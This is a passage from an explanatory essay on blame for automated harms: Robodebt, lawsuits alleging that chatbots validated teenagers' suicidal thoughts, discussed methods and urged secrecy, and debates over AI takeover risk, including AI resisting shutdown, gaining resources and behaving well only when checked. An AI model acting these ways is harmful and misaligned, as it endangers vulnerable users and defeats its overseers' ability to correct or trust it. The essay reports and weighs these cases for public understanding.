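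People who blamed the technology were also partly right. Officers examining every file could hardly have averaged the income of hundreds of thousands of people, and they would probably have noticed many of the errors. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government explain automated decisions in plain language, let independent experts examine the rules behind them and consider having a body audit them. Only two of its 57 recommendations were mainly about automated decisions, but that count is a poor measure of how much the automation mattered, since one good audit might have stopped the scheme in its first month.

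### Whether loyalty shaped the blame

The inquiries and courts did not test whether group identity affected whom people blamed. They were trying to find out what officials had done, so they had no reason to measure the public's party loyalties or prior beliefs.

Australian politicians' statements are consistent with identity-protective reasoning. Michelle Rowland, Labor's attorney-general, blamed the "heartless and disastrous policies of the former Liberal government" (Rowland, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*), while Morrison accused Labor of promoting a "false political narrative". But both had an obvious interest in blaming someone else, and a good deal of evidence supported Labor's accusation. Their statements are even weaker evidence of how ordinary voters reasoned.

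The Dutch inquiries are a little more informative because some of the MPs were criticising their own side. Chris van Dam, who led the first inquiry, belonged to a governing party. The three MPs who completed the second included a member of Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party (Dutch House of Representatives, *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024). Party loyalty evidently did not prevent them from blaming ministers and parliament, though blaming so many people at once may have made this easier.

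Researchers could test whether party loyalty affects whom Australians blame by giving them the same account of a scheme like Robodebt and varying which party introduced it, much as Malhotra and Kuo varied the party labels on officials after Hurricane Katrina. Participants should rate the software, the officials and the ministers separately. If voters blamed ministers less and the software more when their own party had introduced the scheme, party loyalty would be a plausible reason, but researchers would still have to rule out voters' existing beliefs about each party's competence as the explanation.

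## Chatbots and the deaths of young users

Parents of teenagers who died by suicide have sued the makers of the chatbots their children talked to. The public has seen only excerpts of these conversations, mostly chosen by the families' lawyers or the companies, whereas the Robodebt inquiry could read the government's documents.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in a Florida federal court in October 2024, eight months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died at 14. He had spent months talking to chatbot characters on the company's app, Character.AI. Garcia said that the company had made the characters seem human to keep children talking, that the characters had sexual conversations with her son, and that one posed as a therapist.

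The company pointed to on-screen reminders that everything the characters said was made up. Its rules required American users to be at least 13, so Sewell was old enough to use the app. In court it argued mainly that users have a constitutional free speech right to receive what the characters write. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had harmed anyone.

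No jury heard the evidence either. Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report, says the company agreed to settle five cases in 2026, including Garcia's. By then it had barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction for over $32 million, subject to court approval, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales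 Auction* (2026). The bankruptcy is poor evidence about what caused any death, because lawsuits can drain a company's finances even if it would have won them.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died in April 2025. His parents say in the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed that August, that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and within months was telling it about his anxiety and suicidal thoughts. They allege that it validated those thoughts, discussed methods and urged him to hide his plans when he wrote that he wanted someone to find out and stop him.

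The Raines blame both the technology and the company. They say that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", and that OpenAI gave the model, GPT-4o, a lasting memory, a humanlike manner and a tendency to agree with users so that people would depend on it. They also accuse OpenAI of cutting its safety tests short to stay ahead of competitors.

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that ChatGPT had not caused Adam Raine's death and had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it. It added that he was taking a medication that could worsen such thoughts. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the company,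 he also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted.

According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, OpenAI also argued that the harm came from Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, including "unforeseeable use". OpenAI's user agreement required people under 18 to have a parent's consent and banned using ChatGPT for self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

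Misuse is a weaker defence if the company could have foreseen it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It published the estimate six months after Adam died, so the court would still have to ask what the company knew before his death.

Both sides' figures could be accurate. The complaint says that OpenAI's monitoring flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by Adam and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. One reader may take 100 referrals to help as a sign of care, while another may ask why the system continued talking for months to someone it repeatedly referred to help. The 1,275 mentions are also ambiguous, because a reply urging someone to call a crisis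 line may mention suicide. The full transcripts could show which reading is fairer, but *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide* reports that OpenAI submitted them under seal.

In February 2026, a California court grouped twelve lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', so that one judge could handle their shared questions. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), and the parties were still arguing over whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The people in these cases are not all young. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists wrongful-death claims by the families of five people, aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

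### Why liability and cause can come apart

A company can escape liability even if its chatbot contributed to a death. The maker of a defective product can be liable without having been careless, but this rule generally doesn't cover services, so if the judge decides that ChatGPT is a service, the families will have to prove negligence. Courts have also often treated suicide as the person's own act, for which no one else is liable, though they make exceptions.

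A company can also be liable when the cause is uncertain, because a civil jury only has to find a claim more likely true than false. Suppose that in each of 20 cases, the jury is 55% sure that the chatbot contributed to the death, and nothing else is in dispute. The company should lose all 20 cases, although the chatbot probably contributed to only about 11 of the deaths. If each jury is 45% sure, the company should win all 20, although the chatbot probably contributed to about nine of the deaths.

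An earlier illness also does not necessarily excuse a company. Under an old rule of injury law, a defendant cannot escape liability just because the victim was unusually fragile. California courts also use a "substantial factor" test, which allows a harm to have more than one cause.

Some lawsuits may never require a court to decide what caused a death. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed against the company in October. A state can often win a consumer protection case by showing that a company misled the public, without proving that anyone died as a result.

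### What evidence would support each kind of blame

Several of the causes in this table could have been necessary for the same death.

| What people blame | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product design | Similar users do better with a version that steers them to help or ends the conversation | Similar users do equally badly with every version |
| Company incentives | Internal records show that managers cut tests or loosened rules to gain users | Records show that they delayed or changed the product when tests found a danger |
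| Parents | They knew of the danger and could have acted, but did not | The child hid it, or they sought help |
| Mental health services | The person asked for care and could not get it, or a clinician missed clear signs | The person received good care, or never sought any |
| An earlier condition | The person was already getting worse before using the chatbot, and use did not speed this up | The person was stable until heavy use began |

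Blaming the company's incentives is different from blaming the design, because a company's motives don't establish whether its product is harmful. In *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025), the Raines' lawyers promise to prove that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market for billions of dollars. If they do, they will have shown a breach of duty, but they will still need to show that more testing would have changed what happened to Adam.

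Timing is also hard to interpret, since a teenager may turn to a chatbot because he is getting worse. Heavy use can therefore come before a death without causing it. A therapist diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder a few months before he died. His symptoms could have been an independent cause, an early effect of the app, or both.

Another lawsuit against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents his family, says he had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause. This weakens the case for blaming an earlier condition only somewhat, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found no known mental health condition in 54% of the suicides it studied in 27 American states.

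### Whether chatbots worsen or relieve distress

The best trials of 2025 found modest effects or real benefits on average, but they did not follow suicidal teenagers using a general-purpose chatbot.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot, on 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Half used it for four weeks, and half were put on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 without it. But staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, and the people on the waiting list knew they weren't getting the treatment.

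For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025), researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ordinary ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about. On average, participants ended slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less. Those who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not control how long people used it, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, lonely people may have used it more, or both. They also had no group without a chatbot, so they cannot tell whether ChatGPT caused the average drop in loneliness.

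Cause and effect are also hard to establish from surveys. Perlis and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed about 21,000 people and found that daily users had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. In a 2025 survey of 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21, about 13% had asked AI for mental health advice, and 93% of those found it helpful. But that survey could not include anyone who had died, and a chatbot that agrees with everything a person says may feel helpful while making things worse.

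Other researchers have tested the chatbots' answers instead of the effect on users. RAND Corporation researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions about suicide and found that all three needed "further refinement" (Fortune, 2025). They asked single questions, whereas Adam's conversations went on for months.

A chatbot can benefit users on average and still do terrible harm to a few of them. If it seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 981 participants would have only a 9% chance of including such a user.

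### Why the lawsuits cannot give a rate

Individual cases can show that something happened, but to know how often it happens, you also need to know how many people used chatbots and how many of them would have died anyway. Suppose 10 million teenagers use chatbots, and without chatbots 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or 1,000 in total. There would be 1,050 deaths if chatbots raised the risk by 5%, and 950 if they lowered it by 5%. In either case, hundreds of families could find troubling conversations on a child's phone, and lawyers could bring 33 lawsuits.

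The cases also leave out young people whom chatbots helped. A teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue, and may never tell anyone. In an earlier survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These students had chosen the app and were judging its effects themselves, so their answers can't establish how often chatbots help users, either.

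Medical records give only limited evidence of how many patients chatbots have harmed. Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 patients and found 38 whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed them. The true number could be much higher, because doctors record only what they notice or are told. It could also be lower, if some of the 38 would have become worse even without a chatbot.

Better evidence would come from companies' own data. A company that introduces a new safeguard could give it to a random half of its users first and compare how often people in each half later show signs of crisis. It could not ethically withhold a safeguard it knew to work, but companies often don't know whether a new safeguard works.

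### How people divide blame among the AI, its maker and its user

In *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), Gabriel Lima and colleagues ran three studies with 1,153 people on harm caused by AI systems. The more harmful or unfair participants thought an outcome was, the more they blamed the designers and users, but their blame for the AI hardly changed. How much they blamed the AI depended mainly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine. Two people can therefore agree about what an AI did and how badly its maker behaved, but disagree about whether to blame the AI.

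In *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), Minjoo Joo found that people blamed an AI more when its description made it seem human by including a name, age, height and hobby. People who had to divide the blame gave less of it to the company, but people who rated each party separately blamed the company just as much. Surveys about mass shootings also showed more agreement when people rated each cause separately. Character.AI's characters had names and personalities, so a poll that forced people to choose between the chatbot and the company might understate how many blamed the company.

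Users may attract more blame when they share control. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) found that people blamed the driver more than the automated car when both made mistakes. But a driver has a duty to watch the road, and few people would say a distressed child has a similar duty to supervise a chatbot.

These experiments were not designed to test loyalty to a party or another group, or attachment to a particular AI, so they can't show that identity-protective reasoning affects blame. A better test would give people the same account of a death and vary only whether the teenager had confided in a chatbot or in strangers on an internet forum. If devoted chatbot users blamed the teenager's earlier illness more in the chatbot version than in the forum version, and other people did not, attachment could explain the difference, but so could a prior belief that chatbots help people.

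### The companies' defences and other people's judgements

OpenAI's financial interest is enough to explain its defence, without appeal to group identity. The company faces 33 lawsuits, and admitting that ChatGPT caused a death could cost it a great deal of money. The families' lawyers have an interest too. Either side may still be right, so concessions that either makes against its own interest deserve extra weight. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines acknowledge in *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* that ChatGPT sometimes gave Adam crisis resources, though they call them "perfunctory".

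Identity could matter more for onlookers, who have less to gain, but elected officials have not split along party lines. Of the eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026, seven were Republicans and one, Arizona's, was a Democrat. Florida's Republican attorney general had already sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Democrats from California and New York joined Republicans from Kentucky and Pennsylvania in telling the bankruptcy court that any sale of Character.AI must address safety and privacy. These officials have an interest of their own, since suing a technology company over children's safety is popular, but voters in both parties are getting much the same cue from them.

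Profession may matter more. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, supported Character.AI's attempt to appeal Judge Conway's ruling. Its lawyers worried about what would happen to speech if courts did not protect a chatbot's output. Someone can share that worry and still believe the app contributed to Sewell's death, in which case the disagreement is about values rather than facts. Psychiatrists may think first of illness and product designers of design, partly because each group knows most about that cause.

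Young people use chatbots more than older people, but the surveys of users did not cover blame for these deaths, so it is unclear whether opinion differs by age or use. The most attached users are probably the most likely to protect an identity. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many people protested that it restored the model for paying customers within days, and people protested again when it retired the model in February 2026. Some of these users had made friends in online groups devoted to keeping it. If they doubt the Raines' account, they may be defending the group or a companion they don't want to lose, or drawing on months of conversations that helped them. That experience is evidence that GPT-4o can do good, but, like a gun owner's experience of peaceful gun owners, it is weak evidence about a rare harm.

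## Catastrophic risk: autonomous AI or the people who build and use it

No AI system has caused a global catastrophe, so people debating the risk have no inquiry files or court records to consult. Some researchers expect advanced AI to pursue harmful goals of its own. Others think the danger comes from the companies, governments and criminals that use AI, and some of these researchers say that talk of rogue AI distracts from it.

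### The argument that AI may turn against people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that people will by default lose control of any superhuman AI they build, as AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Unless somebody stops them, companies will build AI that is far better than people at almost every mental task.
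2. Developers train such a system by adjusting it until it behaves well in training, so they can neither choose nor check what ends it will pursue afterwards.
3. Almost any end is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so the AI will come into conflict with people.
4. The AI will win, because it can outthink them.

In MIRI's *The problem* (2025), Yudkowsky, Soares and colleagues write that "most possible goals" of a superintelligent AI "would be very bad for us". They add that not knowing what such an AI would do is no reason to think good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

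Critics can reply that developers don't pick an AI's goals at random, just as engineers build bridges that stand even though most possible arrangements of steel would fall down. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that engineers can calculate whether a bridge will stand, while nobody can yet make a comparable calculation about the goals of a large AI model. The two sides disagree about how far training narrows the range of possible goals, which can't be settled by counting those goals.

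A review in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. The last question matters because weaker systems might misbehave first, and people could learn from that if the companies involved slowed down enough.

The International AI Safety Report (2026), which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired with advice from more than 100 experts, is more cautious. It covers loss of control alongside misuse and accidents, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. Someone can therefore think AI itself might become dangerous without thinking it will probably cause extinction.

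### The argument that people are the danger

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna take nearly the opposite view in *The AI Con* (2025). They argue that "AI" is mostly a marketing term, and that chatbots put together likely-sounding text without understanding it. They blame the harm on companies that oversell these products and on employers and governments that use them to replace workers or make decisions about people. They think predictions of doom are another form of hype, because such predictions make the product sound immensely powerful.

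A system doesn't need to understand or want anything to be dangerous. A chess program has no wish to win, yet it beats nearly everyone who plays it. An AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, could likewise pursue a harmful end without wanting it. Bender and Hanna might reply, correctly, that a chess program can only play chess, but that reply gets weaker as companies are giving AI agents access to email, bank accounts and computer code.

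The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take AI's abilities more seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and object to treating it as "akin to a separate species", in a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes. They also stress that calling AI normal does not mean its effects will be small. Their argument about safety runs as follows:

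1. Where mistakes are costly, organisations adopt new technology slowly.
2. They trust a system with important tasks only after it has done well at minor ones, and they can limit what it is able to do.
3. So intelligence alone does not give an AI power over people.
4. Misuse, accidents and the concentration of power are therefore more pressing dangers than an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little hope in building a model that nobody can misuse, which they liken to building "a computer that cannot be used for bad things", according to Austin ML Journal Club's summary, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They would instead treat AI safety like cybersecurity, in which people keep finding and fixing particular weaknesses and never expect to finish.

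This argument assumes that organisations are careful. The Australian officials who ran Robodebt were not, since they dropped checks that staff used to make. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that people were at fault there. But the more often people are careless with automated systems, the less anyone can rely on human control of a dangerous AI. An AI might also do well at minor tasks because it learned in training to look good when people are checking.

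Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MIRI largely about remedies. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superhuman AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, a later defence of the "normal technology" view, argues that such nonproliferation policies are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint. It instead favours resilience, which spreads defences across society. It also warns, as MIRI might, that events may force policymakers into more extreme measures if they don't invest heavily in resilience.

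### How competition can make AI dangerous

Blaming AI and blaming companies are compatible if competition pushes companies to release AI they cannot control. Suppose two companies are racing to build a system worth $100 billion to whichever finishes first. Each can test its system thoroughly or skip the tests. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning, but if only one skips the tests, that company has a 90% chance. The winning system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe if its maker tested it and a 10% chance if not. Each company counts a catastrophe as a loss of $200 billion to itself.

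The table shows how much one company can expect to gain on average, in billions of dollars.

| | Rival tests | Rival skips the tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company tests | 48 | −8 |
| Company skips the tests | 72 | 30 |

The company gains more by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If both companies reason this way and skip them, each expects $30 billion instead of the $48 billion it would expect if both tested, and the chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 10%. A company with no rival would run the tests, because it would expect $98 billion with them and $80 billion without.

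Competition therefore adds nine of the ten percentage points of risk, but only because untested AI is more dangerous than tested AI. Removing the competition would prevent 90% of the risk, and removing the hazard in the technology would prevent all of it, so the shares again add up to more than 100%.

The remedy in this example is institutional even though the hazard is technical. If a government reliably fined a company $40 billion for skipping the tests, each company would do better to run them, whether or not its rival did. Real companies have other reasons to be careful, such as lawsuits and lost customers, and real tests may miss the fault. Still, the example is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe. In a description of their book on Schweitzer Online, their publisher warns that "the world is racing to build" superhuman AI, which is a complaint about companies and governments as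 much as about machines.

Present-day harms could also contribute to a later catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI can worsen other existential risks through its effects on politics and society, even if nobody ever builds a rogue superintelligence. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar path, in which manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms build up until society can no longer recover from a shock. Jan Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence gradually as AI takes over work, culture and government. In these scenarios, people who worry about surveillance today and people who worry about extinction would be concerned with different stages of the same process.

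Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that even these gradual scenarios treat technology as the main actor and leave out the people who would notice what was happening and fight it. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. The criticism is fair for any scenario in which nobody objects for decades. But people in a race may use a technology they would rather not use, because they expect their rivals to use it first.

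### What Americans worry about more

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, asked American adults whether they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. People using AI were the greater concern for 52%, and autonomous agents for 33%. Another 2% volunteered that neither would harm humanity, and 12% gave no opinion.

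Many of the people who chose human misuse were also concerned about AI itself. In the same poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. About a quarter of all adults must have both had this concern and chosen human misuse, even if everyone who picked AI agents, volunteered "no harm" or gave no opinion was among the 73%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

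"People using AI" is also a broad category. Someone who fears terrorists and trusts AI companies would choose it, and so would someone who fears the companies. Fear of the companies may be common, since 74% of respondents had little or no trust in their leaders. Most people on both sides of the question must have supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, because 86% of all respondents did.

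### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The claim that fears about extinction distract from other harms became prominent in 2023. That year, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial alongside similar criticism in the *Washington Post*. The basic argument is that talk of existential risk has effects, such as more hype and investment, that draw attention from the harm AI does today.

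*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions each link in this argument. The release of ChatGPT could have caused both the talk of extinction and the growth in AI investment that accompanied it. Even if the talk did attract investment, it need not have drawn attention away from present harms, because more investment might lead people to scrutinize AI companies more closely.

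In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the part of the claim about the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about present dangers or five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing style. Participants then rated harms including bias, misinformation and job losses.

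The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The table shows how the same headlines changed people's ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of present harms | Scale | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How capable AI is of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
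| How likely they are within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How significant they would be | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the last row gives any support to the distraction claim, and the drop it shows did not recur in the larger experiment a few weeks later. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so they could expect a few apparent effects by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051). The rise of 0.18 was the only figure in the table that met that standard.

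The experiments were probably large enough to detect anything but a small effect. The published p-values imply that the headlines in the June experiment could plausibly have lowered ratings of likelihood and significance by at most about 0.2 points out of 10. Averaging the ratings of significance across the two experiments would give a drop of about 0.15, which is compatible with slight distraction.

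The more serious limitation is that participants could worry about as many things as they liked, while institutions often have to choose. If a regulator has ten inspectors and sends four to study rogue AI, only six are left to examine hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes roughly this point: Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against a simple account in which individuals get distracted, but it leaves open whether agendas, funding and regulators' attention shift. Testing that would mean following budgets, hearings and news coverage over several years. The result could go either way, because alarm about extinction might also persuade a legislature to pay for ten more inspectors.

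### What podcast guests disagree about

If the dispute over catastrophic risk came from open differences in values, people's arguments should diverge where they say what is good or bad. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where arguments diverge in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which has featured many leading AI researchers and executives. The paper, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, covers nearly all of the podcast's first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026.

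They had two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately pick out each guest's conclusions about AI and the claims supporting them. A third, GPT-4.1, compared the two versions and produced a final one. The models classified every claim as a present or past fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or an evaluation. They also filled in claims that a guest had apparently taken for granted. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning, and neither had any reservations about 196 of them.

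On existential risk, the researchers found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. They then used models to classify the pairs, and 82% were classified as real contradictions. For each contradictory pair, they used the models to list the clashes between the speakers' claims and identify which clashes would disappear if the speakers settled another one. The clashes that would remain are the root disagreements.

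The disagreement between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, is typical. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. But LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and thinks good AI systems could contain the damage done by bad ones. Yampolskiy expects AI systems to modify themselves and thinks humanity would get no second chance.

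The table compares how often each kind of claim appeared in the arguments with how often it was at the root of a disagreement. Definitions make up the rest.

| Kind of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cause | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluation | 16.6% | 11.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over what causes what or what will happen, and only a ninth were over values. When guests discussed AI companions, however, about a third of their disagreements were over values, because they differed over whether a relationship with a machine can be as good as one with a person. There were too few arguments on that subject for a precise figure, but the contrast suggests that the method can find disputes over values.

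Humans checked how well the models extracted the arguments, but not how well they classified the clashes between them. The podcast's guests are also unusual people, and its host steers them towards science and technology. Other groups, such as trade unionists or bishops, might have talked more about values.

Koçak and colleagues write that explanations based on worldviews and moral values would not predict this pattern. That seems wrong for at least one such explanation, Kahan's theory that loyalty to a group changes what people believe about causes. The Democrats and Republicans who misread the table about gun bans were making a factual judgment about whether a ban went with more crime or less. If the podcast guests were engaged in identity-protective reasoning, it would also lead them to disagree about causes and forecasts, since they are unlikely to say that they believe something because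 their colleagues do.

The pattern is therefore little evidence either way, since it is about as likely with identity-protective reasoning as without it. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and note that people's stated reasoning may differ from their private reasoning. A more informative study could follow guests who changed employers between two appearances. If researchers who left an AI company soon became much more pessimistic, without any new evidence to explain it, their change of surroundings would be a plausible cause. Even then, some may have left because they were already worried.

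The researchers warn that disagreements that are now about forecasts and causes may become conflicts of identity, and that new evidence would then do less to settle them.

Experts may also disagree because they know different arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, who fell into two broad groups, one viewing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off. That idea is essential to Yudkowsky and Soares's case. The experts who worried least also knew the least about such ideas, but their lack of worry may have come first, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it.

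### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

Before the podcast study, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people who disagreed about AI risk, in a project that ran in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which the institute published in 2024, describes 22 participants in two equal groups. The sceptics were nine "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and two experts on the subject. The members of the concerned group were all experts, whom the institute found through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common.

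Over eight weeks, the sceptics and the concerned participants read, made forecasts and debated online and in video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on this and the concerned participants 31. These were their median forecasts.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
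| AI better than people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The two groups barely converged on the risk by 2100, and many participants said the arguments they heard had not caused their small changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. They agreed that powerful AI was coming, and their views on the next thousand years were not far apart. They differed over how soon AI would far surpass people, how often it would develop deadly goals and how hard it would be to kill everyone. They also differed over an institutional question, how well society would respond.

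The institute also looked for events before 2030 that would change people's minds. One of the best candidates was an independent evaluator finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. But the participants' forecasts implied that learning whether this had happened would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

More general habits of thought lay behind these differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the sceptics distrusted. If a case for catastrophe has four steps, and each has an 80% chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the whole case has a 41% chance of being right. But according to one reader of the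 full report, the concerned group thought that *survival* required many things to go right. If survival requires four things with the same chances, the risk of catastrophe is 59%. Much of the disagreement was about whether survival or catastrophe is the default, which determines which of the two cases needs every step to hold.

The lack of convergence doesn't necessarily mean that participants were stubborn, because a gap in percentage points can be misleading. If everyone accepted a new argument that doubled the odds of a catastrophe, a sceptic would go from 0.1% to 0.2% and a concerned participant from 25% to 40%. Both would have responded equally, yet the gap between them would have grown from about 25 points to about 40. By the end of the project, raising the median sceptic to 20% would have taken evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one,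 and nobody had evidence nearly that strong.

The institute mentions motivated reasoning as a possible explanation for the result. It also found that whether their peers would change their minds was among the most informative things for members of either group. This may reflect loyalty, but it is also reasonable for people to take notice when well-informed people who used to agree with them no longer do. The project could not distinguish between these explanations. Its 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, also cannot represent everyone who thinks about AI.

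In 2025, the researchers published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. The Forecasting Research Institute also checked some forecasts from an earlier, larger tournament, held in 2022 with 169 people. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the superforecasters and the experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

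The groups' forecasts about AI differed in accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that AI models achieved on three tests.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
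| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

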